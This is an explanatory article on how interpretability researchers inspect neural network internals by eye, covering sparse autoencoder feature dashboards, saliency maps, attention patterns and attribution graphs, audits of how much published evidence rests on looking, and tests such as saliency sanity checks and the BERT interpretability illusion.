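# Human visual inspection in AI interpretability and the attempts to automate it

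## What do interpretability researchers inspect by eye?

Interpretability is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs. Developers design a model's training process but not the computations it produces, so researchers have to work out what each part of the model does. Much of this work is visual inspection, in which a person looks at plots, images or example texts and judges what a part does. The material may be a heatmap over a photograph, a list of sentences with coloured words, or a diagram with hundreds of boxes. Researchers have also begun to use language models and automatic scores for this work, because a large model has far more parts than people have time to inspect.

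### The parts under inspection

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its input is a set of numbers, which can encode the pixels of an image or the words and word fragments (tokens) of a text. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes on the results. The last layer produces the output, such as a class name for a photograph or the next token of a text. The smallest working part is a neuron, which computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. That number is the neuron's activation on the given input, and a high value means that the neuron responds strongly.

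Today's language models are mostly transformers, which have two kinds of layer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind as using collections of neurons to process information at each token position, and the other, attention layers, as moving information between positions. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned rule for which earlier tokens to draw on.

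Neurons would be the obvious thing to explain, but many of them respond to a jumble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. In symbols, the SAE approximates a list of activations x as

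x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is a number giving how active that direction is on the present input, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the f values, which pushes nearly all of them to zero on any one input. A feature (some papers say "latent") is one of these directions, hoped to stand for one concept. Nothing in the training objective refers to meaning, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. There can be a great many of them: Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

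A unit is any single part of a model that researchers try to explain, such as a neuron, a feature or an attention head. A circuit is a set of units, along with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. Researchers use visual inspection mainly to describe components, but also to validate the descriptions.

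### Heatmaps and synthetic images

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input that marks the parts said to have mattered for the model's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early version for image classifiers. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the method computes, for each pixel, how much the predicted class's score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and shows pixels with large effects as bright. The resulting map tends to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the coarser grids of activations ("channels") in a late layer of the network. It weights each channel by the average sensitivity of the class score to that channel's activations, sums the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part.

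If a heatmap shows a bright patch over the head in a photograph of a dog, the pixel calculation supports only the claim that small changes to those pixels would have moved the score most. This is weaker than the conclusion a viewer would naturally draw, that the network recognised the dog by its head. Heatmaps can mislead in other ways too.

In feature visualization, researchers synthesise an image to excite a chosen unit, rather than using an existing photograph. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation. On its own, this yields mostly high-frequency noise, so researchers penalise noise, or jitter and rotate the image slightly between steps. These choices affect what the viewer sees.

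One unit in that article shows how seeing more images can change an interpretation. A single synthetic image had two eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might infer that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward. Fur texture was now a better description, and real photographs broadly supported it, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

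### A feature dashboard, line by line

Researchers who study language models mostly inspect text. They run a large text collection through the model, record a unit's activation on every token, and print the passages where it was highest, called the unit's top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues count examples from the dataset among their primary tools for understanding features. They print passages from a feature's top 20 and shade each token from white (no activation) to orange (strongest). For one feature, every printed passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

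A feature dashboard is a page that puts the top-activating examples together with a histogram of activations and the feature's effect on the output words. The best-known public collection is Neuronpedia, a site created by the engineer Johnny Lin, where visitors can search more than 50 million features and similar directions and try out text of their own. Suppose that the dashboard of an invented feature, number 4112, opens with these five lines, with the highlighted words in bold:

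1. Noon ferry **cancelled** because of high winds
2. All flights to Oslo **cancelled** after heavy snow
3. Saturday's match **postponed** owing to frozen pitch
4. Open-air concert **called off** as storm nears
5. Gym membership **cancelled** in March, still charged in May

The histogram below the examples shows activation on the horizontal axis and the number of tokens on the vertical axis. The feature is active on 2,000 tokens of the collection. Its activation is below 2 on 1,700 of these and above 8 on only 40, and all five examples come from those 40. The last item is a list of the output words that the feature makes more likely: *due*, *because*, *after*, *amid*, *owing*. Most readers would look at all this for half a minute and write the label "cancelled events". A label is a short description of what a unit responds to or does. This one is reasonable, but it depends on several decisions,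 some of which the reader didn't make.

Whoever built the page decided which examples to show. Neuronpedia's page for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 model draws on 24,576 prompts from the Pile, a large general text collection. Its page for a feature of a later Gemma model draws on 238,145 prompts from two chat datasets. Chat logs contain few ferry notices, so a page built from them might have shown feature 4112 with five customers asking for refunds.

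A reader may happen to notice any of several patterns in the same five lines. All five involve something not taking place. Four involve bad weather, and in those four a reason follows the highlighted word. The promoted words fit that last pattern rather well, so the feature's main role may be to prepare the model for an explanation, with "cancelled events" describing only the context in which it does so.

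A label can be narrow or broad. "The word *cancelled*" is too narrow for lines 3 and 4, while "cancellations", "disrupted plans" and "bad news about schedules" all cover the five lines but would fit different lines among the next thousand. Real features have the same problem as this invented one. The Gemma 2 page on Neuronpedia gives two machine-written labels for the same feature, "dashboard" and "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". The ten output words that the feature promotes most are all spellings or pieces of "dashboard" and "dash". A sentence about the dashboard of a car fits the short label but not the long one.

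Finally, the reader has to decide how to treat the exceptions. The gym membership is not an event, but most people would ignore the mismatch. The 1,700 weak activations are even easier to ignore, because none of them is among the examples at the top of the page; they might be words like *delayed*, *closed* and *sold out*. Real features often fit their labels less well when they are weakly active. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script and found that, where it was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic script, against 98% where its activation exceeded 5. They argue that the strong activations matter most because they have the larger effect on the model's predictions. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their top examples and suggests showing what share of activations each band of examples represents. Both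 positions are defensible, and the choice between them depends on what the label is for; someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, for example, cannot disregard the range in which it is usually active.

Language models now write most labels because a typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes inspecting that many by hand as infeasible. Labelling still involves choices about examples, pattern, wording and exceptions, whether a person or a model does it.

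### Attention patterns and attribution graphs

An attention head needs a different display because it connects tokens. Its attention pattern is the set of weights that show, for each token, how much the head draws on each earlier one. When the viewer points at a token, the display highlights the tokens it draws on. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) shows a head from a small Qwen model on a text that repeats the species name *Glenea anticepunctata*. A line runs from each piece of the name back to the token just after that piece's previous occurrence. A viewer who knows the literature concludes that this is an induction head, which helps the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Lin and Chanin report more than 36,000 such head dashboards across 37 models.

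Researchers can identify a head's behaviours from its attention patterns but miss the limits of those behaviours. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) picked out three behaviours from the attention patterns of a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. The head connected line breaks to earlier line breaks, the fragments of long words to each other, and the two parts of years, which the model receives in pieces (1776 arrives as 1 and 776). A separate statistical plot of the head's activations also showed three clusters. When the researchers put one year after another into a fixed sentence, they found strong attention only for 1000 to 1986, although the model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way. This cut-off was not visible in the attention patterns they had inspected.

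The most elaborate display is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a substitute model that replaces neurons with features learned by a relative of the SAE. Each active feature becomes a node in the graph. The strength of the arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of their connection. An algorithm then removes the nodes and arrows that contribute little, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows typically remain.

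Researchers can't read an attribution graph directly, so they label each feature from its example texts and merge features into supernodes, groups treated as one because their features seem to play the same role. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. No automatic clustering they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* has since described a language model doing the grouping.

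Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the result with a prompt that stops just before naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin". After grouping, the diagram has an arrow from a "Dallas" supernode to a "Texas" supernode, and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" toward "say Austin". This looks like two-step reasoning. To test this, they suppressed the "Texas" features in the model itself and switched on "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They settled their labels and groupings before measuring such effects, so they could not have fitted them to the outcome. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

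### What the looking is for

The Dallas diagram was a source of hypotheses, which is how Lindsey and colleagues present attribution graphs in general. A careless reading of a graph used this way does limited harm, provided that somebody tests the resulting hypothesis by experiment.

In other cases, the display is itself the evidence for a claim, as when researchers print five passages to persuade readers that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues write that such examples suggest an interpretation but that establishing it takes more work. They then had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 activations per feature matched the proposed description. For the bridge feature, almost all of the strongest activations matched, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions.

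Researchers also inspect by eye to check another method. Templeton and colleagues went through a number of Claude 3 Opus's ratings by hand to see whether they were sensible. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that measured whether their SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them. They relied instead on a combination of signals, and the first they listed was manual inspection of whether the features seemed interpretable. Both checks rely on human judgement, so its errors carry over into whatever it is used to approve.

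Such an instrument can be judged by its reliability and its validity, two terms from measurement theory. A measurement is reliable if it repeats under the same conditions. A reading of feature 4112 is reliable if a second person, or the same person a month later, looks at the same page and writes the same label. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is said to measure, so this reading is valid if the feature really does respond to cancellations. A reading can be reliable without being valid. For example, ten people shown only the first synthetic image in the fur example might all have written the same wrong label, "dog heads".

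Agreement is still easier to observe than validity, because an SAE feature has no known correct label to check against. Kim and colleagues use consensus among several independently generated labels as a proxy for reliability, much as social scientists compare the judgments of several coders. They add a set of automatic scores because labellers who agree may share a bias.

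## How much of the published evidence rests on looking?

Nobody has counted how much of the evidence in interpretability papers comes from visual inspection. Researchers have counted related things, mostly in explainable AI, the wider field of methods for explaining a model's decisions to people, which includes saliency maps. Work on neurons, features and circuits has had only small audits, which have to be read together with what researchers do in practice.

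### Counts from explainable AI

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found 606 papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 with words such as "explainable" or "interpretability" in the title. Of these, 312 introduced a new method for explaining a model. They read the main text of those 312, leaving out appendices, and recorded how each method had been evaluated. In 33% of the papers, the only evidence was anecdotal, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Some quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% and a user study in 22%, with some papers including both.

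The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. An older review that Nauta and colleagues cite found that only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. That review drew on different venues, so the comparison is loose, but its result is consistent with this trend. All these figures are dated, since the review by Nauta and colleagues stops several years before the first large sparse autoencoders.

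The 58% should also be read with some care, because a quantitative evaluation may still measure whether an explanation looks right. Nauta and colleagues distinguish correctness (whether an explanation matches what the model does) from coherence (whether it matches what people already believe). In 73 of the papers, the authors measured only one property of their explanations, often coherence. They might, for example, compare a heatmap with the region an expert expected to matter. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap would mark the water and score poorly on this comparison.

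A much lower figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a professional librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". This gave 18,254 papers. They then kept those whose title or abstract also had a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", which left 253. Three people scored each of these and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 had tested the explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

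That percentage is best treated as a lower bound. The search terms don't include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study". The 18,254 papers also include some that propose no explanation method. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would leave the rate at 7%. For new methods at leading conferences, though, the 22% from the earlier review is the better estimate, because its reviewers read every paper instead of relying on the wording of abstracts.

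The tests that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative.

The 33% is the share of papers whose authors only looked at their own examples, while the 0.7% is the share that ran tests on other people. Researchers who delete the pixels that a heatmap marks and measure how the model's output changes have gone well beyond looking, but their paper would still count as having no human validation. A paper in which thirty volunteers call a heatmap convincing would count as having it, although the volunteers only looked at the heatmap too. For research on the internals of models, the missing user studies matter less because the intended readers are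 mostly other researchers. How often the authors' own reading is the only evidence matters more there.

### Claims that outrun their methods

Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse engineer neurons, features and circuits, grew out of visual inspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the early work as largely manual, with researchers examining individual neurons and reporting what they saw. In recurrent networks, an older type of language model, they found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. More systematic methods followed, including the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property such as sentence length from a layer's activations.

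The closest thing to a count for this branch is a pilot study by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. It covers 186 claims from 50 papers. Each claim received two grades, one for what the method could establish and one for what the wording asserts. Both use a three-step scale, or ladder, that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. The invented feature 4112, with its label "cancelled events", can illustrate the rungs:

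1. Association: the feature is active on text about cancellations.
2. Intervention: switching the feature off makes the model less likely to go on to give a reason.
3. Counterfactual: in one particular sentence, the model would have written something else if the feature had been off.

The grading also put words such as "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the third rung, since readers can take them to mean that a part is necessary or the only one of its kind. By this standard, the wording ranked higher than the method in 99 of 185 claims, or 53.5% (one claim could not be scored). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for the other 23. In the one-rung cases, the researchers had typically shown that changing some components changed the output, then wrote as though they had found the whole mechanism.

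A two-rung gap is possible only when the evidence is on the lowest rung, observation. Only 36 claims had observational evidence, so 23 of those 36, or 64%, used third-rung wording. Of the 150 claims that rested on interventions, at most 76, or 51%, overstated their evidence. The numbers are small, but in this sample claims based only on observation were overstated more often than claims based on interventions.

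The overall rate is sensitive to how the claims are graded. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, did the main coding under human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, graded all the claims using the same fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, with Opus 4.5 at 42%. Excluding gaps that depend only on a definite article or a conventional verb lowers the main figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues also chose papers to cover the main types of method rather than sampling at random, and their confidence interval of 44% to 63% does not account for that choice.

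They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Hedged claims received the same grade as unhedged ones, and several groups have replicated the results of one paper whose wording went beyond its method. The pilot supports the modest conclusion that strong wording is common in the papers it covers.

Counting only the 36 observational claims, about a fifth of the total, would include some evidence that doesn't rest on looking and miss some that does. The observational group includes probes, and nobody has to look at anything to compute a probe's accuracy. The interventional group includes claims that depend on earlier looking. For example, Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku by suppressing its "Texas" features, but people had first read example texts to decide which features to call "Texas".

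### How much two people can inspect

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a typical sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained fourteen SAEs on the attention layers of three small language models. To estimate what share of the features a person could make sense of, two of the researchers together judged 30 random features from each SAE, excluding any that never activated in 100,000 inputs.

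For each feature, the researchers looked at the 20 top-activating examples, a random selection of weaker ones, and the output words that the feature promotes. They set a fairly high bar, looking for a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, they judged 80% of the features interpretable on average, ranging from 60% in one layer to 97% in three others.

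Random sampling protects this procedure against cherry-picking, and including weaker examples helps catch labels that fit only the strongest ones. But the 80% rests only on the judgement of the two authors, who knew they were rating their own SAEs, unlike the raters in some blinded studies. They also rated together, so there is no record of how often they would have disagreed. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and expect that they wrongly passed some features and missed some abstract ones.

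Thirty features also leave a wide margin of error. For a layer with 80% interpretable features, the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 92%. A random sample of 100 would narrow this to about eight percentage points either side, almost regardless of the size of the dictionary (the full set of an SAE's features). A person can therefore inspect enough features to estimate what share people find interpretable. But this interval covers only sampling error, and a larger sample would not correct for a rater who is too generous.

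A sample is not enough to label every feature, because it doesn't show what the features outside it respond to. The fourteen dictionaries hold about 377,000 features, and the two authors judged 420 of them, or roughly one in 900. Samples this small are normal in the field. Kim and colleagues say a typical manual check covers around a hundred features, which is 0.6% of a dictionary with 16,384 features and 0.04% of one with 262,144.

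At half a minute per feature, the pace of a quick look at a dashboard, one person would need about 137 hours to inspect 16,384 features and about 2,200 hours to inspect 262,144, which is more than a year of full-time work. The SAE with 34 million features that Templeton and colleagues trained would take about 150 years of full-time work. Checking 20 examples and the weaker activations for each feature as well would take longer.

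Attribution graphs are slower to inspect. According to *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, fully annotating one, including grouping its features into supernodes, can take a researcher one to two hours. If researchers had to annotate every graph before they knew which were informative, and only a quarter were, as in Lindsey and colleagues' work, each useful graph would take four to eight hours. Each graph covers a single prompt, so measuring how often a mechanism appears across a thousand prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. Hand-annotated graphs are therefore mostly case studies of a few chosen prompts, and the time they take is a large part of the reason for automating the grouping.

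### Looking alone, and looking followed by a test

The 80% figure rests on looking alone. In the same paper, Kissane and colleagues went much further with one feature, which appeared to respond to a repeated word if "board" had followed that word earlier in the text. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature is active on the second "black".

The researchers wrote a simple rule to detect this pattern and ran it over a million tokens. The rule nearly always applied where the feature was strongly active. It also applied in 68 places where the feature was inactive, and the researchers read all of them. The text in these places did fit the pattern, but "board" was clearly not the word to expect next, often because an earlier passage pointed more strongly to another word.

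They also considered a rival label, that the feature is active whenever the model predicts the word "board". The top-activating examples fit this label as well, so inspecting them further would not have shown which label was right. The researchers wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalk-, where the model confidently predicts "board". The feature was inactive, but it became active when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. This rules out the rival label, because under that label the feature would have been active in both sentences.

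An experiment of this kind changes the input, so it tests what the feature responds to but not whether the model uses the feature. To test that, researchers have to change the feature's activation and measure the effect on the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "Texas". A label that describes both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output needs both tests.

Even after an intervention, researchers still rely partly on looking to decide what features represent. If suppressing a group of features makes the model stop answering "Austin", the group matters for the answer, but it could represent "Texas", "southern states" or "places near Dallas". Switching on the "California" features and getting "Sacramento" is stronger evidence for the label, because a vaguer description would not have predicted that particular city. A causal test adds more to a visual reading when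 fewer other readings would have predicted the same result.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers often don't explain why their evidence singles out the mechanism they propose. One of them coded ten papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues, and found that five gave a score or a measured effect in place of that explanation. Three more did so in part. None of the ten had a section that set out the assumptions behind its causal claims. The lack of such a section is a weak criticism, since it is Lin and Liu's own proposal and not an established custom, but the missing explanation is a real gap. Lin and Liu picked the papers to support their position, and they say that the audit can't estimate how common the problem is.

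A proper census would have to separate claims that rest only on looking from those that also have a causal test, which would be hard. In a second audit by Lin and Liu, two people coded the titles and abstracts of 30 papers and agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field has no standard system for auditing experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found both partly right, but the first two had used methods too different for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform and auditing systems that trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Such records would make it much easier to count how many claims ultimately rest on someone's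 reading of a picture or a list of examples.

Even without a census, mechanistic interpretability clearly does not rest on looking alone, since four-fifths of the claims in the pilot were backed by an intervention. But researchers usually intervene on parts that somebody has already named, and a wrong name can go unnoticed if the experiment's result would fit many names. Claims about what individual features mean, and about what share of them is interpretable, are the most at risk of error. A person can test a handful of features as thoroughly as the "board" feature was tested, but the rest of a large dictionary can only get a quick look, an automatic label or no label.

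## When is a striking picture evidence about the model?

Some heatmaps and lists of examples look too orderly to be due to chance, but researchers disagree about how much this order proves. Some regard it as among the best evidence a young science can get, while others think it has repeatedly misled the field. Several well-known failures help settle the question. In most of them, viewers saw a real pattern, but it came from something other than what they thought they were studying.

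### The case for looking

*Reflections on Qualitative Research*, by the Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn (2024), defends visual inspection on the grounds that interpretability is a young field. In a mature science, an experiment often has to decide between a few known theories, and one well-chosen number may be enough. Interpretability researchers don't yet know which theories to compare, and a single number carries too little information to suggest a new one. Olah and Jermyn compare interpretability researchers to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would have missed the answer because nuclear physics did not exist.

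Single numbers also hide most of the data. The standard illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same averages, spread and correlation. When plotted, one is a loose cloud around a line, another is a smooth curve, and a third is a straight line with one stray point. Researchers in established fields know what their usual statistics leave out. Olah and Jermyn complain that some interpretability papers define a metric, assume it tracks the property of interest, and then measure it with great care, although the assumption is the weak point.

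They give an example from their own team's work on SAEs. The usual penalty in SAE training grows in proportion to a feature's activation x, so it shrinks strong activations as well as suppressing weak ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this with the penalty

(A/B) · tanh(Bx)

which has slope A near zero but levels off for large x, leaving strong activations almost untouched. Two summary statistics favoured the new SAEs, often by a wide margin: they preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active features. When the researchers inspected the features, however, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active far too often, in the worst cases more than 10% of the time.

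Here, visual inspection corrected a misleading number, and counting how often features were active then explained what the researchers had seen. Comparing two kinds of SAE also helped. A reader who tends to find meaning everywhere would find it in both, so this habit could not easily explain the difference. However, the result applied only to the SAEs they had trained. A year later, the training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) again included a tanh penalty, this time combined with a threshold that sets weak activations to zero.

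Olah and Jermyn propose separating real patterns from imagined ones by looking for the "signal of structure", a pattern that cannot be an artefact of the measurement or come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands what. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. The cells were too regular to be noise and too intricate to be a flaw in the lens. They would still have been real if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them, so a pattern this strong is evidence even if the researcher cherry-picked it.

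They see the same quality in the weights between curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier and in DeepDream, a technique that alters an image to strengthen a network's responses until elaborate forms appear. In both cases they infer only that the network has some structure. Someone who reads a feature dashboard and labels the feature "cancelled events" makes a stronger claim, about what the structure means.

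The definition also requires ruling out other sources of a picture's structure, and complexity alone cannot do that. Olah and Jermyn exclude some saliency maps on this basis. The maps can be striking, but much of their structure comes from the original image, so a different argument or an experiment is needed to show that they reveal something about the network.

### The case against trusting it

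In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that over-reliance on intuition has produced illusory progress. Their first example is the bell curve, whose points lie mostly near the centre in one or two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions nearly all lie in a thin shell at a fixed distance from it. Neural networks also work in high-dimensional spaces, so intuitions from flat pictures can fail badly.

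Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a method reflects real properties of the model and that the examples on display are representative. A vivid picture makes both assumptions easy to overlook because it gives a feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the model. Researchers can see in it what they already believed, as in a Rorschach inkblot. Leavitt and Morcos therefore advise being more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

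One of their cases concerns neurons that respond mainly to a single class of image, such as cats. These neurons are the easiest to describe, and they look like natural building blocks. In an earlier experiment, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on this selectivity. The networks largely did without the selectivity, and some performed better. A person could have been right that a certain neuron responded to cats and still wrong to think that the network needed such neurons.

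As a remedy, they show how to turn a vague idea into a strong hypothesis. No result could refute the statement that selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them proves little. A better hypothesis is that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. A stronger one is that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They pair this with a rival hypothesis that the network spreads the information over many neurons, in which case removing a direction that combines them should do more damage than removing single neurons.

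Olah and Jermyn trust a pattern more when it is striking, while Leavitt and Morcos are warier of intuitive ones. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a pattern can be striking for its complexity or intuitive for its familiarity. Complexity makes noise an unlikely explanation, but familiarity, as when a heatmap neatly outlines a dog, shows only that the pattern matches what the viewer expected. Both sides accept looking as a starting point, and Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an indispensable first step. The two sides disagree mainly about whether looking alone can ever establish a finding.

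Replacing the judgement with a number does not necessarily help, because researchers can choose a measure that makes their method look good, or report how well it achieved its training objective. A more demanding standard is whether an interpretation helps somebody do something useful with the model. For example, an engineer might believe that a feature prepares a customer service model to explain cancellations, and suppress it to stop the model from inventing reasons for cancelled flights. If this worked better than a plain instruction in the prompt, it would be much stronger evidence for the interpretation than a correlation between the feature and the word *cancelled*. But usefulness is too strict as a general requirement, since a discovery can be real long before anyone finds a use for it.

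### Heatmaps that survive the loss of the model

The best-known test of whether a saliency map depends on the model comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output down to the input, and recomputed the map for the same photograph after each step. By the end nothing of the training remained, so a map that reflected what the network had learned should have changed completely.

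Pixel gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the pixel calculation that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

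With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, a bird in a photograph was still recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks. But the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, a change that a person comparing the pictures would have missed.

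In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, much as a viewer might expect from a working model.

The source of structure that a viewer would have failed to rule out was the input image. This is easiest to see for gradient-times-input, which gives pixel i the value

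Eᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness and S is the score of the class. If the background is black, xᵢ is zero there, and so is Eᵢ, whatever the weights. The other pixels trace the shape of the digit even if their gradients are random. Edges can appear for a related reason. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of the image and changes at its border.

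Adebayo and colleagues also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, and got pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Because people find edges meaningful, such a map will tend to look right whether or not it reflects the model, as Leavitt and Morcos point out.

Researchers still use the randomisation test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a saliency method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, and uses the test to check it on 100 photographs. When all the model's weights were randomised, the area marked in both the original and new maps was about 4% of the area marked in either, although the correlation between the maps was still 0.28. The maps therefore depend heavily on the trained weights, despite their appearance.

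Later work has made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the task and the data. In one experiment, each image contained a digit and a shape, and one model was trained to name the digit and another the shape. Even guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. In an ordinary photograph with one central object, an outline of the object and a correct explanation may look alike.

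The test's result also depends on how similarity is measured. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one popular measure, citing Binder and colleagues (2023), who found that its scores can stay misleadingly high because traces of the input survive when layers are randomised from the top. A failed test is therefore a reason for doubt but not always proof that a method ignores the model. Passing proves even less, because a map of meaningless noise would pass if it were computed from the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

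### One neuron, several meanings

Top-activating examples have no single input image to copy, but they do depend on the text collection they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the collection matters for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and, for a sample of neurons in the last layer, printed the ten sentences from each collection that activated each neuron most.

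In a collection of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron confidently, but each list would have led to a different label. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

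To see how easily such patterns arise, they mixed the neurons' lists with two kinds of control list: ten random sentences, and the ten sentences that scored highest along a random direction, which is a combination of all the neurons with randomly chosen weights. Two people judged each list without knowing which kind it was.

| What the list showed | Lists | Both judges found a pattern | Only one did |
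|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The neurons look meaningful when compared with random sentences, and chance is a poor explanation for their patterns. But they look no more meaningful than random directions, so the structure the judges found was real but not specific to the neurons.

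Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters. The sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to come from a few clusters, so they have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the same direction leads to different clusters in each. Some unusual sentences are extreme in many directions. For example, one question about a rap lyric appeared 56 times in the top-ten lists of BERT's 768 last-layer neurons.

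The pattern can also come from the viewer. In 15 of the 29 lists of random sentences, at least one judge saw a pattern. Some judges found patterns much more readily than others.

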